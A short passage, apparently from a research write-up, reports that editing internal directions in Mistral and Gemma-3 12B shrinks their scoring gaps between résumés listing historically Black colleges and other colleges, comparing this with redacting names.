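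The edit's greatest advantage over redaction is that it can also weaken clues other than names. The same directions worked on the anonymous résumés that listed a college's alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral favoured the historically Black colleges by up to 13.1 points and Gemma-3 12B by up to 10.1. Afterwards, the largest gaps were 2.7 and 4.5 points, both in favour of the other colleges.
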